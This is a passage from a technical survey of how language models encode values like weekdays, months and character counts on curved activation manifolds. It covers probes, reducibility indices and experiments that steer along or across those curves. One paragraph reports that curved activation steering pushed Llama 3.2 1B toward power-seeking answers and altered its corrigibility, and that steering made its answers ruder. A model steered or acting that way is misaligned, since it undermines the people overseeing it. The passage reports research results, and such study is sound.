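Character counts are easier to separate from other properties than release dates are, because Gurnee and colleagues could choose the counts. They wrapped the same prose at many widths, so the same words appeared at different counts, and topic and style had little connection with the count. Line width was still connected with it, since only wide lines reach high counts. Researchers cannot vary a song's release date in the same way, because they cannot change the date of "Bohemian Rhapsody" to 1995 and keep the rest of the song the same.

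### One probe for each value

Another approach is to fit a separate probe for each value, like the 150 probes for Haiku's character count, and examine how the probes relate. *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum, Allen and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this as linear field probing. A linear field probe has a vector Ψ(μ) for every value μ, and the score for μ is the dot product x·Ψ(μ), where x is the activation. The probe's output is therefore a function of μ, such as the probability that a model assigns to each possible value, rather than the single number that an ordinary probe gives.

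Yocum and colleagues prove that the geometry of these vectors determines which functions the probe can read. If Ψ(μ) is (1, μ), the score is linear in μ for every activation, so it cannot peak in the middle of the range. If Ψ(μ) is (1, μ, μ²), the activation (−m², 2m, −1) gives the score −(μ − m)², which peaks at m. The argument is like the one for the Manifold Probe, except that one fixes the activation and looks at the scores for all possible values, rather than fixing the weights and looking at how the output changes with the value in the input.

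In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched that curve. They then fitted probes for nine averages, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. The probes identified the right average with an accuracy of 0.87 in the first layer and 0.99 in the last.

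Probes for neighbouring averages had similar directions. Sarfati and colleagues could also build the probe for 350 from the probes for 300 and 400 without further training. Probes for cats, dogs, horses and raccoons would not form a smooth series like this, so the result is good evidence that the nine averages are values of one ordered quantity.

A successful linear probe is weaker evidence about the shape of the activations. Suppose the activation for an average m is (1, m), so that the activations lie on a straight line. For each candidate value μ, a probe with the vector (−μ²/2, μ) gives the score μm − μ²/2. The score is highest when μ = m, so the highest-scoring probe always identifies the right value. The probe vectors change smoothly with μ and trace a parabola, even though the activations lie on a line. Sarfati and colleagues themselves stress that how a model encodes a value differs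 from how one can read it out.

They also found that a probe that separates 300 from 350 works progressively worse on pairs further along, which they attribute to curvature. The test is informative only if the threshold moves with the pair, because a fixed threshold at 325 would put 350 and 400 on the same side even if the values lay on a straight line. In a plot of their principal components, the activations follow visibly curved paths, which is more direct evidence of curvature.

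Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compare several shapes. For each candidate, such as a line, a circle or a set of separate clusters, they calculate how far apart the values should be. They then look for a linear projection of the activations that reproduces those distances, and measure its errors on new examples. In three small models from different families, dates of birth or of other events fitted a circle best when the question was about who came first, and separate clusters best when it was about the season of a birth.

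A linear projection can turn a curve into a straight line, but not the reverse. For example, dropping the second coordinate of (z, z²) leaves a straight line. In these comparisons, a good fit for a line is therefore compatible with a curve in the full space, while a good fit for a circle is much harder to get from a straight line. Tiblias and colleagues also note that different shapes often have similar errors, so they use statistical tests to choose between them.

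### Directions for writing and reading

In the example with "Tuesday" and "meeting", the direction used to read "Tuesday" is about 37 degrees from the direction used to write it. Garg and colleagues prove that the reading and writing directions can be almost orthogonal for every feature at once, even when a linear function recovers all the intensities accurately.

The construction starts with many nearly orthogonal vectors of length one, c₁, c₂, c₃, …, p and q. The network represents feature i along aᵢ = cᵢ + λp, and a probe reads it with bᵢ = cᵢ + λq. The dot product of aᵢ and bᵢ is close to 1, because cᵢ has length one and the other pairs of vectors are nearly orthogonal. For two different features, the dot product of aᵢ and bⱼ is close to 0, so they hardly interfere.

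With λ = 3, each of these vectors has a length of about 3.2. The cosine similarity between a feature's writing and reading directions is about 0.1, while the writing directions of any two features have a similarity of about 0.9. Someone who compared the writing directions would conclude that all the features were nearly the same. This arrangement requires extra dimensions, and the number required for the proof grows with the fourth power of 1 + λ.

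Limiting the lengths of the vectors restores the alignment. To recover an intensity with an error of at most ε, the dot product of aᵢ and bᵢ must be at least 1 − ε. If no vector is longer than γ, their cosine similarity must be at least (1 − ε)/γ². When γ is 1, this bound is 1 − ε, so for small ε the writing and reading directions nearly coincide. Different features must then also have nearly orthogonal directions. Long reading vectors amplify noise, and training often penalises large weights, so real networks may be closer to this case than to the construction with p and q.

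The difference between reading and writing directions matters when drawing the shape of a curved feature. The similarities between probes describe the reading directions, while the average activation for each value, or the vectors u from the Manifold Probe, describe the writing directions. In Haiku, six components captured 95% of the variance in the average activations for the 150 counts, but only 82% in the weights of the 150 probes.

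## Whether a curve can be broken into one-dimensional features

The six components of Haiku's character count are coordinates, each giving a position along one direction. Any curve can be described this way. On a circle of weekdays, for instance, one number gives a day's horizontal position and another its vertical position. If every coordinate counted as a feature, all features would be one-dimensional by definition. Settling the dispute therefore requires a rule for when a coordinate counts as a feature.

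Engels and colleagues proposed a definition of reducibility in the paper that reported the weekday circles. They treat a feature as a function that gives a list of numbers for some inputs and is inactive for the rest. The feature is reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split them into two groups, a and b, in either of two ways.

One possibility is that the feature is separable, meaning that the groups are statistically independent:

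p(a, b) = p(a)p(b)

The paper's example is latitude and longitude. A place name usually activates both, but they are two facts about the place.

The other possibility is that the feature is a mixture, meaning that b stays at zero for some share w of the inputs:

p(a, b) = w·p₁(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)·p₂(a, b)

Here δ(b) puts all the probability at b = 0, and the two parts of the sum have no points in common. A code with one direction per breed of dog is a mixture, because the beagle direction is zero for a text about a poodle. A feature is irreducible if rotating and shifting it never produces either kind of split.

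Engels and colleagues then restated the superposition hypothesis so that an activation is a sum of many irreducible features, each in its own low-dimensional subspace. Without the irreducibility requirement, any two features could be bundled together and called one two-dimensional feature. They also proved that the number of nearly orthogonal subspaces can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions in the activation space. The exponent in their guarantee shrinks with the square of the number of dimensions per feature, which may strongly favor features with few dimensions.

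### Degrees of reducibility

Real activations are too noisy to meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced each with an index. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I(a; b) is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing a provides about b. The minimum is over all rotations. A feature with a low index is close to separable.

The mixture index is

M(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²])

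where the maximum is over all directions v and constants c. In two dimensions, this means finding the line with the largest share of points in a narrow band around it. The width of the band depends on how far the points typically lie from the line, and the paper sets ε to 0.1. A high index means that the feature is close to a mixture, so an irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

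Each index catches cases that the other misses. *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a researcher's reading notes, gives the example of two features that share a plane but never occur together, one active for 60% of the inputs and the other for 40%. Along the direction of the second, 60% of the points are at zero, so the mixture index is about 0.6. But the features are far from independent, so the separability index is 0.97 bits if their intensities vary. A round Gaussian cloud has independent coordinates, so its separability index is zero, but its mixture index is only about 0.08.

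Suppose the seven days of the week are equally common and always at full intensity. If each day has its own orthogonal direction, six of the seven days are at zero along the Tuesday direction, and the mixture index is 6/7, or 0.86. If the days lie on a circle, a line can pass through at most two of them. The band is too narrow to include a third, so the index is 2/7, or 0.29.

The circle is also far from separable. The best rotation runs one axis through a single day, such as Tuesday. The other six days then form three pairs, and the days in a pair have the same coordinate along that axis. This coordinate takes four values, with probabilities 1/7, 2/7, 2/7 and 2/7, so its entropy is 1.95 bits. The other coordinate identifies the day completely, so the mutual information between the two is also 1.95 bits, though noise would lower it.

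Taken literally, however, the original definition makes even this circle a mixture. The line through Tuesday and Friday contains two sevenths of the points, and the definition accepts any share above zero. Every finite set of exact points is reducible in this sense, while even slight noise leaves no points exactly on a line. Whether a feature counts as reducible therefore depends on the indices, and neither has a natural threshold. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they measure "a possibly subjective 'degree' of reducibility".

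### Searching for irreducible features

Engels and colleagues used the directions in SAE dictionaries to find candidate multidimensional features. If a network has an irreducible feature that fills a plane, two dictionary directions are enough to rebuild it, but both would have to be active almost every time the feature appears. Because training penalises active directions, the SAE should instead learn many directions spread around the plane, with only a few active for each input. Neighbouring directions will have a high cosine similarity, so a group of similar directions may indicate a multidimensional feature.

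The procedure has three steps:

1. Group the dictionary's directions by cosine similarity.
2. Run activations through the SAE, set every direction outside one group to zero, and rebuild the activations from what remains. Skip inputs for which nothing in the group is active.
3. Look at the principal components of the rebuilt activations, or compute the two indices on them.

In a test on artificial data, the points lay on two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space. The SAE had 64 directions, and the grouping recovered both circles almost exactly.

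For GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 directions from the seventh layer into 1,000 clusters and looked through about half of the clusters. They found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. They then scored all 1,000 clusters by multiplying the separability index by one minus the mixture index. Days ranked 9th, months 28th and years 15th. If the ranks were random, the chance of all three landing in the top 28 would be about 1 in 50,000, so the score picks out something these circles share. According to *Notes on Geometry Papers*, most GPT-2 clusters have a separability index below 0.2 and a mixture index above 0.4.

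The ranking is less reliable for discovering new features. Engels and colleagues had found the three circles by eye before scoring them, and eight other clusters scored higher than the weekdays. A different way of combining the indices kept days and years near the top, at 8th and 12th, but moved months down to 105th. In Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 of 2,700 clusters and found days and months again, but no other clearly irreducible features. They aren't sure why they found so few interpretable ones. There may not be many, most may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may miss them, or some of the high-scoring clusters may have a meaning nobody has recognised.

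### What a flat plot leaves out

The definition applies to a whole feature, but Engels and colleagues computed the indices only in planes, averaging the scores over up to four pairs of neighbouring principal components for each cluster. This leaves out the bends that Modell and colleagues found along a third component in Mistral's circles of days and months. The months also extend beyond a single plane in the word embeddings studied in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026), where they form one circle in the first two components and another in the next two. The second circle has about 44% as much variance as the first and goes round twice a year, so January and July fall on the same side of it.

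These bends change the mixture index. In a space of d dimensions, any d points lie on a common flat surface with one dimension fewer, as two points in a plane lie on a line. With only seven days, extra bends therefore push the index up:

| Arrangement of the seven days | Dimensions | Largest share on one flat surface |
|---|---|---|
| Circle that goes round once a week | 2 | 2/7 |
| The same, plus a circle that goes round twice | 4 | 4/7 |
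| The same, plus a circle that goes round three times | 6 | 6/7 |
| Seven orthogonal directions | 6, after subtracting the average | 6/7 |

The loop in the third row is the one that makes the days exactly orthogonal when its circles have equal weights. The mixture index can't distinguish this loop from seven separate features, though a defender of curves would call it a single bent feature.

The same calculation shows why a circle in a two-dimensional plot is weak evidence against separate features. Seven orthogonal directions, one for each day, form a perfect heptagon in calendar order when projected onto the plane whose axes are cos(2πn/7) and sin(2πn/7), where n is the number of the day. The mixture index is 2/7. Principal component analysis does not favour this plane over any other if all seven days are equally unlike one another, but its first two components will span it if neighbouring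 days are even slightly more similar than distant ones.

Finding the days in one cluster doesn't show whether they can be broken into one-dimensional features either. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues kept links between directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. Suppose each day's direction is the sum of a shared "weekday" direction and one of its own, all orthogonal and equally long. Any two days then have a similarity of exactly 0.5, just enough to keep them linked. A better check is how much of the variation between days lies in the plane. A flat circle has all of its variation there, while seven orthogonal directions have a third.

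### Between one day and the next

Intermediate values would greatly strengthen the case for a curve. If activations filled the whole loop, no flat surface could contain more than a few of them, however many dimensions the loop occupied, and the mixture index would stay low. Engels and colleagues looked for such values in Mistral with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". They plotted the layer 30 activations at the day's name in the plane where the seven days vary most. The "very early" version of each day was closer to the previous day, and the "very late" version was closer to the next. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect. Their clusters in Mistral also contained a few intermediate values, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

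Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test with exact times. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" for 22 clock times and all seven days. Early times moved the activation towards the previous day and late times moved it towards the next, but never by more than 6.3 degrees. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If position on the ring tracked time continuously through the week, a shift of 6.3 degrees would correspond to about three hours, but noon and midnight are twelve hours apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activations about as far.

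Llama does represent the time of day, but mostly outside the plane of the weekdays. The first principal component followed the hour and lay at 88 degrees to that plane, and 99.8% of the variation between hours was outside it. "Midnight on Tuesday" is therefore roughly a Tuesday vector plus a midnight vector. In the terms of Engels and colleagues, the moment in the week is separable into a day and an hour, much as a location is separable into latitude and longitude. The day and hour are independent partly because the experiment paired every hour with every day, but the near-right angle is a property of Llama.

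Gupta and colleagues then looked for intermediate positions in ordinary text. They collected 49,678 web page excerpts, each ending in the name of a day, and used a third of them to find the weekday subspace. The rest fell into seven clusters with nothing in between. When the researchers swapped the final day for each of the other six, the preceding words moved all seven points together but didn't rotate them around the ring.

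They also tried sentences in which the day was uncertain, such as one about a flight that usually leaves on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday. The activations varied mainly along the spoke of a single day, as if that day were present at a lower intensity. They would have fallen between Monday and Tuesday if uncertainty moved an activation along the curve, or if two separate features were both half active. The result is hard to explain on either account, though it fits Olah's condition that intensity acts as scaling.

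Interventions gave similar results. When Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation around the ring at a constant speed, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. When the model was predicting hours, moving the activation along the ring barely affected its prediction.

These results make it hard to treat the weekdays as a continuous feature, at least in Llama. They also reveal a gap in the mixture index. Engels and colleagues explain the index with the idea that an irreducible feature should fill its plane, with no region where the points are concentrated. Seven tight clusters are highly concentrated, but they still get a low score because the index measures only concentration along a line.

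The words "weekend" and "winter" complicate this conclusion. The tests with excerpts and clock times covered only activations at the names of the days, so they can't rule out other words with positions in between. But "weekend" may be an eighth state, and a set with one or two extra states is still not a continuum.

### Rebuilding the ring from separate features

Peng and colleagues regard a curve as a pattern in the activity of separate features. They point out that a ring can arise in two ways. The features' directions may form a ring, or the features may have unrelated directions but be active in a pattern that traces one. If the atomic theory is right, the features' intensities contain all the information in the activation, so the ring should still appear when we ignore the directions.

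They tested this on Google's embedding model with 366 short texts, one for each date of the year, including 29 February. They picked twelve month-related features from their largest SAE and recorded only their intensities, which gave twelve numbers per date instead of the original 3,072. In a plot of these numbers, each feature has its own perpendicular axis, so similarity between the features' directions can't contribute to the shape. Principal component analysis still produced a ring like the one in the full embeddings.

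Peng and colleagues rebuilt the loop of colours from eight features, each of which was also active for ordinary texts in several languages and for paintings. The features therefore have a meaning beyond the loop, which arbitrary points on a curve would not have. But the texts and paintings are the examples that activated each feature most strongly, and the researchers picked both the colour and month features by inspection, so the results illustrate the theory more than they test it.

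The ring also depends on how the features overlap. Suppose each date activated only its own month's feature, always at the same intensity. The 366 dates would then collapse to twelve points, all equally far apart, and a plane would show them in calendar order only by chance. For the ring to appear in order, some features must also be active for dates outside their own month. For instance, the January feature could peak in mid-January and fade to zero by mid-February, as the February feature rises.

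In that example, the January feature is zero for ten months of the year. The mixture index for the twelve intensities is therefore at least 0.83, so the feature counts as a mixture. In the first two principal components, the same dates form a continuous ring and have a low index. Whether "date" counts as reducible therefore depends on the number of dimensions used to compute the index, even for the same model.

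Prieto and colleagues gave their autoencoders word lists in which each month is by construction a separate feature, either present or absent, so the right answer is known. Principal component analysis of the entries for the twelve months puts them in a circle even without a network, because neighbouring months occur together more often. One trained network also arranged the months in a circle. No two of their directions were orthogonal, but a linear decoder still recovered the twelve months with an R² of 0.98. Twelve one-dimensional features can therefore form a circle and still be easy to read individually.

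### Evidence that could separate the two readings

As with distant character counts, we can test whether two distant months are ever active together. If the months are separate features, the activation for a passage that mentions both March and September should fall near the middle of the ring. If a single feature takes one value at a time, activations should fall there only when the feature is weak or absent. The test works only where a text can support two values at once. An activation at the word "Tuesday" will nearly always represent only one day, whichever account is right.

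One could test this more precisely by rebuilding the embeddings of all 366 dates from the twelve month features and examining the errors. If the errors have no pattern, the features have captured the whole ring. If the errors rise and fall smoothly within each month, the SAE has approximated a curve with twelve pieces. A larger SAE would probably use more pieces, whereas an atomic feature should still appear in larger SAEs.

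Where the pieces fall also matters, as it did for character counts. When Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with ten directions on points spaced evenly around an artificial circle, the directions spread around the circle with no natural starting point. SAEs with different random seeds should therefore divide hue in different places, unless the network has separate features for red, orange and yellow. Months are less useful for this test because their names already divide the year.

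A hidden variable, such as the season, can produce a ring of months even when no two months occur in the same sentence, because it affects which other words appear near each month. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, took the statistics behind a set of word embeddings, removed every sentence containing two months, and found that the ring largely survived. A lack of direct co-occurrence therefore doesn't show that the ring comes from the network's computation.

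### Statistics and use

Both indices describe a distribution of activations, so they depend on the texts given to the network. For example, cities lie on irregularly shaped continents, so a city's latitude gives some information about its longitude. The two would be independent if places filled a rectangle. A corpus of travel writing could make latitude and longitude look less separable than a corpus of shipping reports would, even in the same network. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and involves no interventions.

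In an appendix, they consider an alternative definition based on how the network uses the feature. Given a set of prompts, a subspace of the activations counts as a representation if copying its contents from one prompt's activation to another's always makes the model give the first prompt's answer. The representation is reducible if it splits into two perpendicular subspaces that each pass the same test, and if the rest of the network can process the two separately and add the results without changing the answer. They didn't make this their main definition because it requires a chosen set of prompts, which rules out an automatic search.

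Under this alternative, the same activations can be reducible for one task and irreducible for another. One direction through the circle is enough to pick out the weekend. To work out which day comes two days later, a network has to tell all seven days apart, and rotating the circle by two sevenths of a turn would be a natural way to find that day.

A good score on the statistical test also doesn't guarantee that a model can use the shape. GPT-2's weekday circle ranked 9th out of 1,000, but the model correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is", about as many as the 7 expected from guessing. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. In those two models, Engels and colleagues could change the answer by changing the position on the circle.

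## Whether models compute with the curve

GPT-2's circle of weekdays shows that a model may not use a shape that appears in a plot of its activations. The model does no better with months. It correctly answered 10 of 144 questions of the form "Four months from January is", and guessing would give 12. Engels and colleagues also mention work by Michael Hanna and others, who found that GPT-2's activations for the numbers from 0 to 100 form a U-shape that has no causal effect on the model's answers. To find out whether a model uses a shape, researchers have to move an activation to another point on the shape and check whether the output changes to match.

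### Moving a day around the circle

Engels and colleagues did this with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which can do calendar arithmetic when the question is in words. Mistral answered 125 of the 144 month questions correctly and Llama answered 143, but both got only about 60% of the weekday questions right. Both failed when the same kind of sum was written as "5 + 3 (mod 7)", so their skill seems tied to the calendar.

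In "Two days from Monday is", the experiment changes the activation at the word "Monday". The researchers first used PCA to reduce the activations at that position to five components. They then fitted a linear function from those five numbers to two, so that each day landed as close as possible to its place on an evenly spaced circle. They call this a circular probe. To turn Monday into Thursday, they replaced the activation with

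h̄ + B(c′ − c̄)

Here h̄ is the average activation over all the questions, c̄ is the probe's reading of that average, and c′ is Thursday's point on the circle. B converts a change in the reading into the smallest change in the activation that produces it. The new activation therefore contains Thursday's position on the circle, and everything else in it is average. Without the averaging, some other part of the activation might still encode Monday, and the model might use that instead.

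In every weekday question, they moved the point on the circle to each of the other six days, and they did the same for months, which made 294 and 1,584 changes. Each time, they compared the scores the model gave to the original answer and to the new one. As a benchmark, they also replaced the whole activation with one from a real question about the new day. In the early layers, changing only the point on the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation, especially for weekdays. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the question.

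The circle method also usually did better than swapping all five components, but the comparison is not entirely fair. The swap left information about the original day in the rest of the activation, while the circle method averaged it out.

The match with full replacement is more informative, because it bears on whether the days have separate directions. Suppose each day had its own orthogonal direction and a later layer took a dot product with each. For an unmodified Thursday, the Thursday direction would score 1 and the others 0. Keeping only the plane of the circle and averaging out the rest would still leave Thursday with the highest score, but its lead over Wednesday and Friday would shrink from 1 to about 0.11. A change that weak should have much less effect than full replacement. Since the effects match, most of what the models use about the day in these early layers seems to lie in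 the plane.

Changing the day within a circle found without labels also changes the model's answer. In layer 8 of Mistral, when Engels and colleagues changed the day within the plane from their SAE clusters, the original answer was on average 2.01 points below the new one, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted to the labelled questions. The SAE plane carried over better to other layers. In layer 6 it gave a difference of 2.32 points, while the fitted plane from layer 8 had no effect.

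### Angle and radius

The same method can move an activation to points where no real weekday lies. Engels and colleagues tried 100 angles and a range of radii in layer 5 of Mistral, from the centre of the circle to twice its usual size. The day in Mistral's answer depended on the angle. This rules out a code in which a larger radius means a later day and fits Olah's condition that intensity should act as scaling.

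It does not show that the model treats the circle as continuous. If a later layer took dot products with seven directions spread around the plane and picked the largest, each day would correspond to a wedge of the plane, and the radius would not affect which day was picked. This would match what Gupta and colleagues saw in Llama 3.1 8B, where the output changed quickly only between days.

The experiments establish that the position in the plane is an input to the calculation, but the sweep does not show how Mistral adds two days to Monday. Mistral could rotate the point around the circle, or it could have learned a separate answer for each combination of wedge and number of days.

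### A curve in the activations and a curve in the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B four kinds of sums, with weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "Alice is 7 years old. Bob is 5 years older than Alice." They studied layer 28 of 32 at the last token of the question, just before the model answers. Their curves therefore describe the answer, whereas Engels and colleagues had changed the starting day in the question.

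To draw the curve, they reduced the activations to 64 principal components, averaged them over all questions with the same answer, and ran a smooth curve through the averages. They drew a second curve for the model's outputs, each of which is a list of probabilities, one for every possible answer and one for all other tokens together. They averaged these lists for each answer, took the square root of every entry, and drew a smooth curve through the results. Taking square roots makes the straight-line distance between two points correspond to the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The Hellinger distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

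When Llama answers "Thursday", it gives most of the remaining probability to nearby days. The outputs for weekdays and months therefore form loops, while those for letters and ages form open curves. The activations follow the same pattern. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how well distances between activations match distances along the output curve. The first two rows of the table give these correlations, and the other rows come from the steering experiments described below.

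| Measurement | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with output distances, along the activation curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with output distances, in a straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Departure from natural outputs, steering along the curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Departure from natural outputs, steering in a straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
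| R² between the activation curve and the path recovered from outputs | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| R² between the activation curve and a straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

For letters and ages, the correlations of 0.999 are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers supplied the order of the values when they drew both curves. Even if the 91 ages had 91 orthogonal directions, all equally far apart, a curve drawn through them in order would have segments of about equal length, so the distance along it would grow with the difference in age. The same would hold for the outputs, and the two sets of distances would correlate almost perfectly. The correlations for weekdays and months are stronger evidence, because the order came from the activations themselves, as the angle in the first two principal components.

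On a flat, evenly spaced circle, straight-line distances would have a correlation of about 0.98 with distances around the circle. The correlation is 0.89 for Llama's weekdays and only 0.53 for its months. This suggests that the months at this layer bend well out of a single plane, unless uneven spacing explains the low correlation.

Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the comparison on the network that predicts images of a car in a valley. A linear probe recovered the car's position with an R² of about 0.95, but straight-line distances between activations had a correlation of only 0.06 with distances along the output curve, because the activation curve folds back until its two ends nearly meet. Distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99. The method partly guarantees this high correlation, because the researchers calculated the "outputs" from how close each activation was to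 the average for each position, rather than using images.

### Along the curve and across it

Steering provides a more direct test. Wurgaft and colleagues compared steering along a curve with steering in a straight line, which Modell had not done when steering release years. They moved the activation from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps along each path and recorded the outputs for 16 questions at every step.

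Along the curve, the probability moved through the values in between. On the way from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer became Tuesday, then Wednesday. Along a straight line, the probability jumped between values that were not neighbours, which the paper calls "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight lines, unrelated tokens became more likely than any single day, month, letter or age.

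The researchers measured how far each output was from the nearest point on the output curve. They calculated this distance as −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), where p is the output and q the nearest point, and summed it over the 50 steps. The total is zero if every output is one the model might produce naturally. On average over the four tasks, the total was 2.8 times as large for straight steering as for steering along the curve.

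The two methods also differed in how much of the activation they replaced. Straight steering replaced all of it, while curved steering replaced only the 64 components and kept the rest of each question's own activation. This difference can't explain why straight steering also did nearly three times as badly on weekdays and letters. Those tasks have only 49 and 48 questions, so 64 components are enough to hold all the variation between them, and the two kinds of replacement are equivalent.

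The jumps are hard to explain if the weekdays lie on a flat circle and the model reads the angle. A straight line from Tuesday to Friday misses the centre of such a circle, so the angle still passes through Wednesday and Thursday. It does so within the middle 29% of the path, or about 14 steps if the path has 50, and at less than half the usual radius. A model that skips those two days either can't read the angle at such a small radius or doesn't keep its answers on a flat circle. The low straight-line correlations suggest the second explanation, although both could be true.

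Llama could have learned the order of weekdays and ages from its training text, so Wurgaft and colleagues also used an arrangement that exists only in the prompt. They assigned unrelated words, such as "film" and "rain", to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama a list of 2,048 words produced by moving at random between neighbouring points. Given such a prompt, the model learns to predict words that are next to the current one on the grid, and its activations form a curved sheet. Steering along one axis of the sheet moved the predicted position up or down the grid and left its column almost unchanged. Steering in a straight line again produced jumps. Ordinary text doesn't put "film" next to "rain", so the sheet can't come from how often the two words occur together there.

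In a further experiment, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B questions with larger numbers of days, up to 20, which made the model less certain. When they grouped the questions by the size of the number, the groups formed circles stacked into roughly a cylinder. Steering around a circle kept the days in order, and the outputs were more spread out on the circles for larger numbers. Separate coordinates can thus represent the day and the model's confidence in it.

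### Working backwards from the outputs

The reverse experiment starts with the outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve, for example from Thursday to Sunday, and marked 20 distributions on it. They then searched for a path through activation space that would make Llama produce those distributions in order. They started with a straight line between the average activations for the two ends and adjusted it by moving ten control points in the first 32 principal components. They moved the points only to reduce the Hellinger distance to the target outputs, so the search used no information about where the activation curve runs between the ends.

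The search found paths that curved towards the one that real activations follow. For weekdays, months and letters, the R² between the recovered path and the activation curve was 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the R² with the curve was only 0.47. This is better evidence than the distance correlations, because many activations could in principle produce the same output, and the search could have found others.

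The search was partly constrained, though. For every task except weekdays, the researchers added a small penalty on changes in the path's distance from the origin, because the search could otherwise drift into unusually long vectors that also worked. The R² also does not measure the path's movement in directions along which the original curve hardly extends. The result therefore shows that, within the region where answers normally lie, natural outputs come from activations near the curve. Llama might also produce natural outputs from quite different activations outside that region.

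Both directions of the experiment depend on tasks with a known structure. Averaging the activations for "Thursday" requires knowing which questions have that answer, and the average hides any variation among them. In all four tasks the value is also the answer, so the order of the values can appear directly in the next-token probabilities. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that for refusal, flattery or persuasion the relevant structure may be much less visible in the output. They also changed only the answer, and leave steering intermediate quantities to future work. The weekday circles of Engels and colleagues and the line-break experiments on Haiku are better evidence about those quantities.

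### When the straight path is good enough

If straight steering leaves the curve, it may seem odd that single steering vectors work as often as they do. Part of the answer is that a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. For an arc that spans an angle θ, the ratio of its length to the straight line between its ends is

(θ/2) / sin(θ/2)

For neighbouring weekdays on a flat circle, the path along the circle is 1.03 times as long as the straight path, and the midpoint of the straight path lies at 90% of the radius from the centre. For days three apart, the path along the circle is 1.38 times as long, and the midpoint lies at 22% of the radius.

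Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, tested this on artificial data whose curvature they could set. They placed two groups of points on patches of a sphere in a 512-dimensional space and moved points from one group towards the other. Their curved method adds products of the activation's entries as extra coordinates, moves in a straight line in that larger space, and converts the result back to the original space. When the sphere was large and the patches nearly flat, the curved and straight methods performed about equally. On small spheres, straight steering pushed points far off the surface.

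Their results on real models are mixed. In Llama 3.2 1B, curved steering raised the probability of choosing a power-seeking answer by up to 47 percentage points, against 16 for straight steering. Straight steering was slightly better for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), at 21 points against 17. It also made the same model's free-form answers much ruder, with another model scoring the change at 85.7 out of 100, against 26.1 for curved steering. In Phi-3.5-mini, curved steering had the larger effect on rudeness, scoring 100 against 61.

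Curvature alone is unlikely to explain all of this. In Phi, straight steering moved each of the four multiple-choice behaviours by less than three points but moved the four free-form traits by 61 to 90. Raval and colleagues also found that different clusters of activations for the same behaviour need different steering vectors. A single vector is therefore a compromise between them, whether the clusters lie on a curved surface or reflect several separate features.

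Personas are a closer parallel to the weekdays, because there are other personas between any two. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) gave three models about 2,000 character descriptions, such as a paediatrician who avoids conflict, and averaged each character's activations over 40 questions. To steer from one character to another, they followed the shortest route through similar characters and smoothed it into a curve. They then compared the route's length with that of a straight line.

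For the quarter of pairs with the largest ratio, the curved route worked better than the straight one in all three models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity among a steered character's answers rose from 0.58 to 0.72, and the share of personality scores that moved steadily towards the target rose from 0.52 to 0.69. For the quarter with the smallest ratio, the two methods performed about equally. Xu and colleagues recommend the curved route when the ratio is above 1.2, which applies to about 60% of random pairs. The ratio can exceed 1.2 without a strong bend, because their distances count unusual directions as longer, and a route made of hops between 2,000 points in about 20 dimensions will be longer than a straight line even if the space is flat.

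The study includes a control that follows the same route without smoothing. It had a similarity of 0.67, so most of the gain in similarity came from passing through real characters. Smoothing mattered more for how steadily the personality scores moved, which measured only 0.58 without it.

Most steering vectors connect only two values, so they have no intermediate values to pass through. A refusal vector, for example, runs from the average activation for one kind of response to the average for another. How well steering works depends on whether the same shift suits every input. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested this on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed the same way, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering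 vector.

In the same study, vectors made with seven styles of prompt pointed in noticeably different directions but steered about equally well. Successful steering therefore shows that a straight shift along the vector moves most activations from one region to the other, which can happen whether the feature lies on a line or on a gentle curve. It doesn't show that the vector is the feature's one true direction.

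### Several features changing at once

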